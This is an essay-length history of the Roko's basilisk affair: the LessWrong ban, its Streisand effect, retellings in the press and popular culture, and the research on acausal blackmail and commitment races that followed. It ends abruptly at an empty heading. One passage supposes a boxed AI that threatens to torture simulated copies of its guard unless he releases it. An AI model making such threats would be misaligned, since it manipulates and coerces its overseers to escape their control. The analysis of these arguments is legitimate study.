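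One reader accused waitingforgodel of killing 6,790 people on average because somebody had deleted a blog post. The reader got this figure by multiplying 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, by the world's population of about 6.79 billion. Others added that extinction would prevent every future life, so the true figure would be far higher. Several readers treated the threat as a serious attempt to do harm, although it is hard to believe that anyone could predict the effect of a few emails so precisely.

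waitingforgodel denied that this was blackmail. A government that fines drivers $100 for not wearing a seat belt changes the cost of driving without one, and few people call that blackmail. Yudkowsky had made a rule that he would delete certain comments, and waitingforgodel had answered with another rule.

Yudkowsky ignored the threat, just as he had advised people to do with distant blackmailers. One reader agreed, arguing that giving in would encourage future trolls. But refusing protects a target only from a blackmailer who adjusts to the target's policy. Waitingforgodel did not adjust and went on punishing deletions, so the two reached the outcome neither wanted.

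### The debate over an open policy

In mid-December 2010, a user suggested that LessWrong at least admit publicly to the ban. The proposed text explained that the moderators considered one topic to be a basilisk, that readers would not come up with it themselves, and that posts discussing it in too much detail would be removed. The user also proposed testing people who wanted to know more. A moderator would warn those whose answers suggested they would regret reading the idea, but they could still read it if they insisted.

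Others thought such a notice would send new members looking for the secret. One new member had already looked for it and did not understand the fuss. Another user coined "Roko's Rule": at least once a quarter, somebody will recommend hiding the basilisk and so introduce it to a new generation of readers.

The ban's defenders could cite comments from readers. Under waitingforgodel's post, one person who had never seen the argument was pleased that Yudkowsky had censored it and resented anyone who made it more likely to reappear. Another said it was the only thing they knew that they wished they didn't know. The user JoshuaZ distinguished a true basilisk, which would require the argument to work, from a "pseudo-basilisk", the distress the argument caused whether or not it worked. The distress was real, and a moderator could reasonably remove a post for that reason alone.

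One defender argued that the usual objections to censorship did not apply. Censors usually want to protect their own power or stop people from doing something, such as using cryptography or building bombs, and the defender thought Yudkowsky had neither motive. The defender also argued that either Roko's post was false and did not deserve protection, or it was true and no informed person would want to read it.

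Critics replied that people learn from seeing why a false argument fails, and that the ban also covered conversations that would have shown why Roko's did. One asked whether LessWrong should delete posts about Pascal's wager in case somebody believed them. The defender conceded that a censor also needs a positive reason to remove something. Some readers' distress was a reason to remove Roko's post, but a weaker reason to remove comments explaining why those readers had nothing to fear.

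Those who believed the idea was dangerous could not explain why without spreading it, so they had to ask for trust. Some users thought Yudkowsky had earned that trust with his writing on other subjects. Others replied that experts tend to be overconfident just outside their field, and that being an expert in decision theory did not make him good at predicting how people online would react to a deletion.

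Yudkowsky asked one critic whether the critic's theory required him and several other long-standing users to be "really stupid" about something obvious. The critic replied that they might not disagree much about the danger, but that Yudkowsky was underestimating the harm of censorship. Censorship "makes the field look like a joke", the critic wrote, and would make it much harder to persuade scholars outside the Institute to take friendly AI seriously. This reply, written within months of the ban, is an early version of the claim that ridicule discouraged serious work, but it was a prediction, and the critic did not name any scholar who had been put off.

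### Whether secrecy slowed the theory

In the December debate about a public policy, another commenter argued that the ban was slowing the research itself. The commenter asked readers to imagine a small group of people in the early 1970s who have just thought of molecular machines. Some of them fear that such machines could destroy the world and want to keep the idea secret. Physicists and chemists are best able to judge whether the machines could do that, but the advocates of secrecy will not let anyone explain the idea to them until the group has a complete theory. The group therefore has to develop the theory without their help.

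The commenter thought LessWrong was in the same position. The few people working on a formal theory of acausal decisions believed that only the finished theory could show whether the danger was real, and they wanted no discussion until then. The commenter considered the danger an illusion and wrote that the fearful theorists were "actually retarding the development of the theory", arguing that if they stated exactly what they feared, other users could show them that, at least for human beings, there was only a pseudo-basilisk. The commenter added that talk of upset readers was convenient for supporters of secrecy because it drew attention away from the underlying question in decision theory.

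This is a plausible account of how secrecy might slow a theory. When very few people work on a subject, a mistake they all share can last a long time, and outsiders are most likely to find it. But the story about the 1970s was explicitly hypothetical, and the commenter did not identify any result that the ban had delayed. The same comment described discussion on LessWrong as "free and fearless, except for this one thing". If so, people could still publish on decision theory there as long as they avoided one scenario.

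Another user made a much broader claim, that the ban had ended LessWrong's usefulness as a place to discuss friendly AI and decision theory in any depth. The two users' claims conflict on how far the effect reached. Their comments show that some people on the site believed in 2010 that the ban was holding back research, which is weaker evidence than a change in what researchers published would be.

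### How the ban ended

The moderators kept removing discussions of the basilisk for years, sometimes leaving whole pages of "comment deleted". According to *Roko's basilisk*, these discussions were generally full of counterarguments. About two and a half years after the original post, while the subject was still banned on his own site, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread for LessWrong users on Reddit and finally joined the debate.

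In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger announced on LessWrong that the ban was no longer in effect, though moderators could still delete particularly poor discussions. The index of posts that also lists *New LW Meetup* (2015) dates the post to 5 October 2015. Bensinger did not say when the ban had ended, so the official ban, counted from 24 July 2010, lasted up to five years and ten weeks.

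### Yudkowsky's account in 2014

By then Yudkowsky had explained himself at length on Reddit, writing in 2014 that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He had been shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture people, had promptly posted it on the internet. Yudkowsky had feared some unknown variant of the idea, and he saw no reason to leave the post up, since no variant could benefit anyone.

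These reasons differ from the ones he gave in 2010, when he wrote about nightmares and about giving distant agents a motive. The two accounts are compatible, since he already had doubts about the danger in 2010. But his angry reply never said that Roko's own scenario was wrong, and it implied that Roko had come up with a "genuinely dangerous thought", so readers had good reason to conclude that he took the argument seriously. In 2014 he admitted that he should have made his view clear.

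Yudkowsky compared the post to the deadly image in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", from which the modern use of "basilisk" comes. In the story, villains spray-paint the image on walls and decent people try to remove it. Since nobody gains anything by seeing such an image, Yudkowsky thought it didn't matter whether Roko's argument was likely to be true.

He also wrote that, as a matter of professional ethics, people with expert knowledge of such hazards should never discuss them. They should not even explain why a particular version fails, because somebody might repair it. He had just broken this rule himself, with "some reluctance", by describing two of the obstacles the basilisk would face.

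### Whether publication had any benefit

To test this reasoning, suppose that publishing an idea would bring a benefit *B* and has a probability *p* of causing a harm of size *H*. A simple rule is to publish only if *B* is greater than *p* × *H*. If *B* is zero, the rule forbids publication at any probability above zero, so Yudkowsky was right that the probability does not matter in that case.

If publishing has any benefit, the size of *p* matters again. If *B* is 1 unit and *H* is a million, one should publish only if *p* is below one in a million. A moderator would then have to estimate *p* for the unknown variants, and Yudkowsky gave no estimate. He could have argued that torture by a superintelligence is so bad that almost any *p* is too high, but that argument has the same weakness as Pascal's wager, because one can justify banning nearly anything by imagining a large enough harm.

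Roko's post had at least one possible benefit. If he was right about CEV, people at the Institute needed to know before anyone built such an AI. But as an intern there, he could have told them privately. The extra benefit of posting publicly was probably small, though not zero, since other people might have noticed something the staff had missed. Yudkowsky's judgement about the original post seems defensible.

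Deleting the comments that criticised the post is much harder to defend. A good rebuttal might have helped readers whom the idea had frightened, and might also have helped people prepare for a real AI that tried something similar. In the discussion of Bensinger's post, one reader imagined an AI kept isolated in a box. The AI tells its guard that it will create and torture billions of copies of him unless he lets it out, and that he may already be one of them. The reader thought that a guard who had met such arguments before would be less likely to panic.

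Another problem with the rule for experts is that if they never explain why a hazard is not real, nobody else can tell a mistaken fear from a justified one, and the experts may never discover that they were wrong. Silence makes more sense if a rebuttal would reveal most of what somebody needs to cause harm. Yudkowsky thought the basilisk might be such a case, but by 2014 he also believed that nobody on Earth knew enough to make it work.

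### How the ban drew attention to the basilisk

The rule for publishing does not settle whether to delete something that people have already read. That depends on how deletion would change the number of people who go on to see it. If each reader faces the same small risk and gains nothing, deletion is the better choice if it reduces that number and the worse choice if it increases it, again at every probability above zero. Yudkowsky's own assumptions therefore count against the ban if it brought the argument more readers than it kept away.

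The deletion very probably led more people to read and think about the post than would have if Yudkowsky had left it alone. In late 2010, a commenter who had worked on related problems at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, considered this the obvious result and thought the deletion had also caused more alarm than anyone anticipated. The commenter still sympathised with Yudkowsky's motives and thought that knowing the idea had a negative expected value for the overwhelming majority of people, though new information could easily change this estimate.

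The commenter said that Yudkowsky also recognised the deletion as a mistake. Another user understood this to mean that he should have asked Roko privately to take the post down, not that he should have left it up. A private request would have avoided most of the publicity and left curious users no notice to find or public scolding to quote.

The ban is an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people look for it. Users could not describe what Yudkowsky had banned, so for months they called it "the Forbidden Post". Mitchell Porter later wrote on LessWrong that nobody had openly discussed whether the threat made sense before the topic was "hurriedly hidden away", and "thus a legend was born". Several critics in 2010 thought that anyone who had spent a few years on the internet should have foreseen the effect. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that he had no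 idea it would happen.

Bensinger considered the ban a bad strategy whether or not the argument was dangerous. In his view, if Yudkowsky thought somebody might repair the argument, he should not have used it to teach Roko a lesson in public. If Yudkowsky did not think so, or changed his mind after more analysis, Bensinger thought continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real information hazards.

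A reader of Bensinger's post partly defended the deletion by arguing that people hear only about censorship that fails. Reddit moderators can remove comments without the commenters noticing, and a program on the site's technology forum deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone found out. So one famous failure doesn't show that censorship never works. But this defence applies to quiet deletion, and Yudkowsky had announced his in capital letters.

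The ban also seems to have frightened some of the people it was supposed to protect. One reader told waitingforgodel that they had not taken Roko's post seriously when it first appeared, but became distressed when they saw that Yudkowsky had censored it and concluded that other people must consider it a real danger. The reader still did not think the argument worked, and attributed much of the distress to existing anxiety, depression and isolation.

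A 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users gives a rough idea of how common such worries became. Of the 1,606 people who answered a question about whether the basilisk had ever made them anxious, 142 said yes, 189 said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 said no. Participation was voluntary, so these proportions may not hold for LessWrong users in general. The survey also cannot separate the effect of the argument from that of the ban, since everyone who answered could have heard about both.

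While the ban lasted, some anxious readers emailed RationalWiki's editors because they could not discuss the basilisk on LessWrong. In 2014 Yudkowsky complained about how RationalWiki had presented the argument. A commenter in LessWrong's *Todays xkcd* thread replied that RationalWiki might well have misrepresented it, but that Yudkowsky could hardly object to people learning about the basilisk there after he had censored discussion of it on LessWrong for years.

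## How the press and popular culture retold the episode

The ban kept LessWrong's users from saying much about the basilisk on their own site, so mostly outsiders told the story, and it changed as it spread. Roko had argued against building a certain kind of AI, but later writers said he had urged people to help or fund one. He had reported that one person had nightmares, but within four years writers were describing several people close to a breakdown.

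### RationalWiki and the reversed argument

RationalWiki's editors were among the first outsiders to write about the affair. Sceptics had founded the site in 2007 to refute pseudoscience, usually with mockery. The editors first mentioned the basilisk in their article on LessWrong, then wrote a separate one, *Roko's basilisk*, because frightened readers were emailing them. A LessWrong user called cousin_it had coined the name in early 2011, but it did not start trending on Google until late 2012.

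David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator who also wrote more than 3,000 comments on LessWrong, was one of the article's most persistent editors. He started posting on LessWrong in October 2010, so he was probably not the Gerard who argued with Roko that July. In *Reliable Sources*, the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains reports that Gerard began editing the article in early 2013 and returned to it hundreds of times. Gerard had earlier called the affair "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong" and predicted that every history of the site would include it. TracingWoodgrains thinks he set out to make the prediction come true. The portrait is hostile, TracingWoodgrains admits to strong opinions about the matter, and Gerard declined to comment. The account of his motives is speculative, but anyone can check his edits in the wiki's records.

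By October 2015, the RationalWiki article opened by calling the basilisk a futurist version of Pascal's wager, "an argument used" to suggest that people should adopt singularitarian ideas (roughly, that a superintelligence will soon transform the world) or even donate money to them. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger objected that nobody ever cited an example of anyone using it this way. The editors had dropped the phrase "an argument used" by March 2021, but their introduction still linked the basilisk to financial support for such ideas.

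Further down, the same article quoted Roko's proposal to replace CEV with a goal that ruled out such threats, and explained that he had partly wanted to point out a flaw in CEV. Someone who read only the introduction would probably believe he had meant the opposite.

Bensinger tentatively suggested that other websites had copied the mistake from RationalWiki. He quoted a writer at Outer Places, who reported that Roko wanted everyone to be "working to appease an omnipotent AI", and a Business Insider piece whose moral was that people had better help the robots improve the world, or the robots would kill them. Neither passage mentions RationalWiki. The writers may have made the same mistake independently, since a story about an all-powerful being who punishes the unhelpful resembles familiar sermons.

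Bensinger pointed out that asserting "if P, then Q" is not the same as arguing for Q, and his point applies to both versions. In both, people were told to escape the punishment by helping the AI, whereas Roko had used the punishment as a reason not to build the AI.

Bensinger also thought the difference mattered for people's reputations, because using a bad argument to extort money is a much more serious charge than owning a blog where somebody else once posted one.

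Roko's post offered frightened donors a lottery ticket as a cheap way to satisfy the AI. Someone who knew only about that scheme could reasonably have mistaken it for advice to donate. Roko's clearest statement against building such an AI was in the comments, which Yudkowsky deleted along with the post.

### Slate and the growing number of nightmares

On 17 July 2014 the online magazine Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" and suggested that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". He also wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown.

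In July 2010, Roko mentioned only one person, an anonymous member of the Singularity Institute. The claim that more than one person was affected came from Yudkowsky, whose deletion notice referred to psychological damage to "at least some readers" without giving a number or describing the damage. The mention of a breakdown seems to have come from the New York Observer, where a reporter in 2012 repeated a rumour that somebody had removed the discussion after a reader had a nervous breakdown. Auerbach's sentence seems to combine all three accounts and attribute the result to Yudkowsky.

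By October 2021, a Wikipedia article said that, according to Yudkowsky, the basilisk had given some readers nervous breakdowns. LessWrong users argued over whether the sentence should stay. One thought it had to, because nobody could cite a specific denial by Yudkowsky. A former Wikipedia administrator replied that editors need strong evidence to add such a claim, not to remove it, and that none of the three sources cited for it supported it. The former administrator traced the claim back through the Observer to Roko's remark about one person, and compared the process to a game of telephone.

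The former administrator was right that nobody had documented a nervous breakdown. But this history leaves out the deletion notice, in which Yudkowsky claimed that readers had suffered psychological harm. It also leaves out Auerbach's sentence, which is closer to Wikipedia's than the Observer's is because it refers to several people and gives Yudkowsky as the source. Auerbach and the Wikipedia editors seem to have exaggerated a real statement that Yudkowsky had not supported with any details.

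### xkcd and the reaction on LessWrong

In November 2014, Randall Munroe's webcomic xkcd ran a strip about the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player pretends to be an AI locked in a box and tries to persuade another player to let it out. In the strip, the AI wants to stay in the box. Munroe mentioned the basilisk only in the text that appears when a reader holds the cursor over the picture, where he joked about building an AI that would torment everyone who failed to make fun of the "Roko's Basilisk people". He did not explain the argument.

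LessWrong's users were expecting visitors, and some joined in the joke. In the site's thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one user proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI, so that the next time someone claimed LessWrong was terrified of the basilisk, users could agree and offer to sell them one.

Others were annoyed. A regular reader of the comic expected many people to hear of the AI-box experiment for the first time alongside an unimportant and very speculative idea that Munroe had invited them to mock. Another user wrote that the basilisk "tars LW's reputation" and blamed Yudkowsky's original reaction. These users were already worried in 2014 that mockery of the basilisk would affect how people saw related subjects.

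Yudkowsky's response gave people more to talk about. In a long comment on Reddit's xkcd forum, he attacked RationalWiki, which nobody there had mentioned. The forum's moderators removed the comment as antagonistic and later restored an edited version. In the LessWrong thread, one user suggested that Yudkowsky should have sounded amused and admitted that he had overreacted, that everyone else had overreacted to him, and that nobody had been at their best.

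It also emerged in that thread that Yudkowsky had banned a number of people from a LessWrong Facebook group a few months earlier. Several of them had taken part in discussions of the Slate article. He replied that he had been banning everyone who made stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were only one of his targets, though "a perfectly legitimate" one. One of those banned had spent months wondering what they had done wrong.

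### Grimes, Musk and *Silicon Valley*

The Canadian musician Grimes gave the basilisk a much larger audience. The video for her 2015 song "Flesh Without Blood" includes a character called Rococo Basilisk, a pun on rococo, the ornate eighteenth-century style. Grimes said that an AI would torture the character forever, but that the character was also "kind of like Marie Antoinette". In 2018 Elon Musk made the same pun on Twitter and contacted her. Grimes later said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke, and the two began a relationship.

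Journalists then had to explain the basilisk to people who followed celebrity news. In its article on the couple, The Conversation presented the reversed argument as the basilisk argument itself. It told readers that anyone exposed to the idea must decide whether to help create the basilisk or to stall it and "risk the consequences".

The version in which a future AI punishes people who did not help it also worked best in comedy. In a 2018 episode of the HBO series *Silicon Valley*, the programmer Gilfoyle decides to work on a new AI because "our digital overlords" will punish anyone who did not help them gain power. According to the publicity for Grimes's song "We Appreciate Power", listening to it would show support for future AI overlords, who would then be "less likely to delete your offspring". Neither joke would work with Roko's own conclusion, which would have given Gilfoyle a reason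 to turn the job down.

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (Freethought Blogs, 2020) described the basilisk as by then "basically a meme used to mock LW, or tech geeks more broadly", and said it was unclear how seriously people on LessWrong had ever taken it. The argument rested on at least four premises that almost nobody outside LessWrong had heard of, so most people who knew the joke had little chance of judging the reasoning behind it.

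### The comparison with religion

*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a 2018 article by the anthropologist Beth Singler in the journal *Implicit Religion*, treats the basilisk and similar thought experiments about superintelligence as examples of implicit religion. Scholars use this term for commitments that take a religious form, even among people who consider themselves secular.

Auerbach had made a related point in Slate. He wrote that for Yudkowsky and many LessWrong users the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses humans and transforms the world, "brings about the machine equivalent of God itself". RationalWiki's editors put it more rudely, advising readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer".

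The comparison with religion does not depend on anyone having accepted Roko's argument. Someone can think the basilisk is nonsense and still expect an almost all-powerful being to arrive soon and either save or destroy everyone. If that person also gives most of their income to influence the outcome, the comparison is fair.

Auerbach said he worried less about the basilisk than about "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality". He may have had in mind arguments like one described in RationalWiki's article, in which Yudkowsky held that it would be right to torture one person for 50 years if this spared enough other people a speck of dust in the eye. According to the same article, the Singularity Institute once used similar arithmetic to claim that it saved eight lives for every dollar donated. LessWrong's users could reject the basilisk and still find these calculations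 convincing.

Some members of the community have described the same tendency themselves. In the xkcd thread, one user who had long idealised Yudkowsky "to an unhealthy degree" was grateful that the affair had shown he was human, but still trusted his judgement far more than their own. Another user had got over a similar fascination with Yudkowsky and was trying to get over one with the blogger Scott Alexander, then known on the site as Yvain. In 2025 The New York Times quoted Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which has close ties to LessWrong. She thought that expecting AI to bring either utopia or everyone's death was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

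The comparison with religion is about how people hold a belief, so it cannot settle whether the belief is true. A person might treat a forecast about AI as a creed even if there is good evidence for it. The comparison helps explain why the reversed version of the argument spread so easily, because people who have heard of hell already know a story in which it is prudent to serve a powerful being before it arrives.

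### Who believed it and who was harmed

Auerbach wrote about believers in the basilisk without saying how many there were, and Bensinger objected that the number was relevant to Auerbach's argument. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, RationalWiki and similar sites spread the assumption that LessWrong users had accepted the argument for the basilisk. But RationalWiki's editors stated in their article that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocated the basilisk as true. They complained instead that both advocated almost all the premises that led to it.

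The evidence suggests that very few people believed the argument. LessWrong's users broadly rejected it when Roko posted it, according to the site's wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*. RationalWiki's editors, who were critical of LessWrong, agreed that the original comments contained extensive refutations. They also reported that some commenters were upset because they thought reading the post had made the AI more likely to punish them.

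Gwern, a well-known LessWrong user, wrote that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". Gwern also found it funny that people made confident claims about who the basilisk had affected, and how, without knowing anyone it had affected.

Few of the basilisk's supposed believers have been named. One is Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of MIRI who later joined the neoreactionaries, an anti-democratic movement that grew up online. In 2013 he told other neoreactionaries that people were "foolish" not to take the basilisk seriously. Even his remark is ambiguous, because someone can take the idea seriously without expecting an AI to torture them.

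More people were distressed by the argument than believed it. A minority of LessWrong users reported anxiety in a 2016 survey, and according to RationalWiki's editors, others suffered serious distress even though they were fairly sure the problem was silly. The number of anxious people is therefore not a reliable count of believers, and the anxiety could have been real even though few people believed the argument.

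A commenter under Bensinger's post described one man who had been "hideously upset". The commenter thought the man was not autistic, but felt very strong emotions and was prone to anxiety and obsession. This is one person's opinion of one case, but Auerbach's suggestion about autism had even less support.

RationalWiki's editors mocked LessWrong, but their article also includes a long section to help LessWrong readers and others who are worried about the basilisk. They list the many assumptions that would all have to be true for the threat to be real, and remind readers that no decision theory is binding on a human being. They also recommend spending time with people outside LessWrong and, if the anxiety continues, seeing a therapist. LessWrong offered less help than this in public while the ban lasted.

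The best-documented case of belief is that of Ziz LaSota, though the argument she believed differed from Roko's. In 2025 The New York Times reported that she had been preoccupied with the basilisk. The Zizians, a small group that news organisations have linked to six deaths, are named after her. The newspaper quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe she "would be tortured until the end of the universe" by a coalition of all unfriendly AIs if she kept trying to save the world.

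LaSota's fear was nearly the opposite of what Roko described. His AI was friendly and punished people for doing too little to save the world, while she feared that hostile AIs would punish her for trying. In 2014 Yudkowsky had said he was worried about unknown variants of the argument, and LaSota's fear shows that a variant can torment someone whether or not it is sound. Her fear does not show that the basilisk led to any of the deaths. She was describing her own state of mind, and a preoccupation with the basilisk could as easily be a symptom of other troubles as a cause of them.

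### The basilisk in 2026

Popular retellings have been less careful about this connection. The web series The Why Files covered the story in a 2026 episode, *Roko's Basilisk*. According to its publicity, people were having nightmares "within hours" of the post, and the idea inspired a cult and ended with "six people dead". But the only nightmares Roko reported were in the post itself, so they must have started before the post was published.

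In this version, the basilisk is forbidden knowledge that endangers anyone who learns it, and the old ban is used to attract readers. James Felton had used the ban in the same way in March 2025 for IFLScience, a popular science site. The headline of his article, *Roko's Basilisk*, called the basilisk the "banned" thought experiment that readers might regret reading about. Bensinger had announced the end of the ban more than nine years earlier.

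Other writers in 2026 used the basilisk to discredit people who worry about AI. In July, West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quoted a long passage by Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs, a YouTube channel about software. Brown called the basilisk a belief and pointed out that it came from the website of Yudkowsky, who had since co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He also supported his case with Auerbach's twelve-year-old sentence about several users near breakdown.

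Brown conceded that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk. He still thought the story revealed what powers they expected a superintelligence to have, and that hearing it changed how outsiders imagined AI, even when somebody told them not to take it seriously. Both points are reasonable, and they hold even if nobody believes in the basilisk. The blogger who quoted him went further and wrote of "True Believers" terrorised by "a vengeful God casting you into hell". The blogger then dismissed the whole AI movement as absurd, although one can think AI is dangerous without accepting any of Roko's premises about simulations or decision theory.

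In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (September 2026), Albert Burneko used the basilisk to criticize people who build AI. He was responding to two engineers at the AI company Anthropic, one of whom had quit, who had warned on Twitter that AI might kill everyone. He argued that most people in the industry who make such predictions carry on with their work and want everyone else to accept AI as inevitable. He understood the basilisk as advice to help create the AI in case it punishes those who refuse, and he saw the same fatalism in it, calling it an enticement "to abandon the concept of human intention altogether".

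Burneko wanted people to be able to decide together not to permit a technology that could kill them all. This is a good objection to the reversed argument, which treats the AI's arrival as settled and lets people decide only whether to support it. Roko had reached a similar conclusion about his own AI in 2010, when he sided with the mob with pitchforks.

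## Research on acausal commitments from 2010 to 2022

The ban covered only one scenario on one website, so researchers could still publish on the decision theory behind the scenario, and some did while outsiders were retelling the story. The main works of the period were a technical report on blackmail, a long paper on cooperation with distant civilisations, a forum post about agents who commit too early, and a research agenda that cited the other three.

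### Blackmail in a MIRI report

During the ban, two researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, wrote openly about blackmail. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked what procedure would identify the best action available to an AI, and tested the standard answers by imagining that someone blackmails the AI. MIRI issued the first version as a technical report in 2014, and a 2015 conference accepted a shorter one. Bensinger announced the end of the ban in October 2015.

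In one case, an AI that plays the stock market faces a rumoured scandal, which has a 0.4 per cent chance of being true and would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the rumour is true and can predict the AI's response writes to ask for $100 million. The researcher sends the letter only if the rumour is false and the AI will pay, or the rumour is true and the AI will refuse. An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays, and loses about $100 million on average, compared with $600,000 for an agent that refuses.

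In another case, an early form of the mechanical blackmail, the researcher has a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. A CDT agent pays here too. Soares and Fallenstein proposed that the AI instead choose a policy, which specifies what it will do after each possible observation. The best policy includes refusing to pay once the virus is running.

A CDT agent will not always bind itself in advance, even though doing so seems to solve the problem. In the retro blackmail problem, the researcher already has the AI's original source code. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself to refuse to pay.

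A CDT agent turns down the rewrite. It reasons that the researcher is studying a copy, and nothing it does now can change what the copy does. If the copy would refuse to pay, the agent is safe anyway. If the copy would pay, the researcher will release the virus, and an agent that can still pay will lose $100 million instead of $150 million. The agent might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite. The researcher finds the same reasoning in the stolen code and releases the virus. An agent that treats the copy's decision as its own accepts the rewrite, and the researcher doesn't release the virus.

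Soares and Fallenstein concluded that programmers cannot count on an AI to repair its own decision theory. A CDT agent that improves itself will deal well with predictions based on its code from then on, but will remain vulnerable to anyone who has an older copy. In 2010 Yudkowsky had told Roko to leave acausal trade to a friendly AI. On this argument, whether the AI handles it well depends on the decision theory its builders start it with. They had no finished theory to give it, and Soares and Fallenstein admitted that nobody had satisfactorily formalised the reasoning that lets an agent treat a copy's decision as its own.

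They described these cases without warning readers or mentioning Roko. But their blackmailer exists at the same time as the AI and sends it a message, whereas acausal blackmail involves no message. MIRI's staff could evidently publish on threats and predictions during the ban, but it is harder to say whether they would have published on a threat from an agent who does not exist yet.

### Cooperation across a large universe

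The most ambitious work of the period, Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), was about helping strangers. It starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Anyone who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5. Each player therefore gets $5 if everyone answers D and $38 if everyone answers C.

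An agent that follows causal decision theory defects, just as it does against its own copy. A player who takes her own answer as evidence of the others' answers cooperates, and Hofstadter called cooperation on this basis superrationality.

Oesterheld then argued that the universe is probably so large that it contains many agents who reason like us but want different things. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to her, or build a flourishing society, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who value art and science. Elsewhere, one of those agents faces the reverse choice. If the two reason alike, each has grounds to help the other's cause, although neither will find out what the other did.

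The link between any two agents can be weak. If one person's cooperation makes each of a billion similar agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more of them to do so. The agents she helps need not be the ones who help her, as long as some agents who can benefit her are in a similar position and think about it in a similar way.

Oesterheld thought these agents would gain the most if they all pursued the same compromise goal, a weighted sum of everything they value. An agent that adopts this goal makes an acausal commitment, because it gives up some of its own aims based on how agents it can't affect will reason. He also thought that ensuring future AIs reason correctly about decision theory might be among the most effective things altruists could do.

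Oesterheld described acausal trade as "mostly informally discussed" and kept it separate from his own proposal, which was based on superrationality. Traders need models of each other, such as copies of each other's source code, and they can get stuck in a loop, each trying to predict the other's prediction. Superrational agents need only be similar. He therefore recommended superrationality to people, whereas writers usually discussed acausal trade only for superintelligent AIs.

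He worked openly. He invited LessWrong's users to comment on a draft, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017) lists a talk he gave on the paper at a London conference for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He expected that anyone promoting the idea would eventually run out of people willing to think about "such seemingly speculative topics", but he attributed this to how speculative the subject seemed, not to the basilisk.

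### How a commitment race works

Oesterheld's agents gain by binding themselves to cooperate, but in 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo described how agents could ruin one another by binding themselves too soon. His post was about agents that choose only by expected consequences, even when someone has maliciously shaped their options. He called them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat.

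Suppose two agents can share $10 if they agree on a split. If both keep negotiating, they will settle on $5 each. Either can instead commit irrevocably to taking $9. If the other learns of this before making its own commitment, it accepts the remaining $1 because it would otherwise get nothing.

| | B keeps negotiating | B commits to $9 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps negotiating | A $5, B $5 | A $1, B $9 |
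| A commits to $9 | A $9, B $1 | A $0, B $0 |

Let *p* be the probability that B commits. A then expects 9(1 − *p*) dollars from committing and 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*, from negotiating. Committing is better for A whenever *p* is below 0.8, even if B is more likely than not to commit. If each side commits with probability 0.8, neither can gain by changing that probability, and they both get nothing 64 per cent of the time. Each gets $1.80 on average, although each would have had $5 if both had negotiated.

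B loses the race if it learns of A's commitment before making its own, even if A lives in a later century. Agents that predict one another without contact are in effect reading one another's thoughts, so Kokotajlo thought that they could not bluff and would always be under pressure to commit. They would all gain if everyone first learned more about the world and about one another, but each gains by committing while it still knows little.

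Even agents that only want to resist bullies can end up at war. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use different definitions of fairness, both taken from bargaining theory. For example, suppose they have 12 units of energy to divide, and A can use all 12 but B can use at most 6. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two shares, which gives them 6 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, in this case two-thirds, so A gets 8 and B gets 4.

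If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A asks for 8 units and B asks for 6, but only 12 are available. Each asks only for what it considers fair and sees the other as a bully it has committed to punish.

Becoming updateless increases the danger because it amounts to making many commitments at once. An ordinary commitment settles what an agent will do in one situation, such as receiving a particular threat, while an updateless agent's policy covers everything it might observe. The policy settles the agent's response to every threat it might receive, including those it has not yet thought about. A perfect reasoner could work out all these responses before becoming updateless, but a real agent has to decide how long to think first, and in a race to commit it will want to stop early.

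When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He was later glad that he could not really commit himself, as an AI could by changing its own code. He argued that the stakes justified much more thought than people had given them, though he did not claim that such disasters were the likely outcome. In September 2020 he added that he considered this one of the most important things to be thinking about.

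One commenter objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. For example, if a driver playing chicken puts on a blindfold, her opponent gains nothing by throwing away his steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is a kind of commitment too, so drivers might race to put on blindfolds. Another commenter suggested committing only to a procedure in which the two sides, when they met, would agree on a description of the world and then apply a bargaining rule to it. This would let them keep learning, but they could still disagree about the rule, as the two AIs with 12 units do.

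### Yudkowsky's answer to unfair demands

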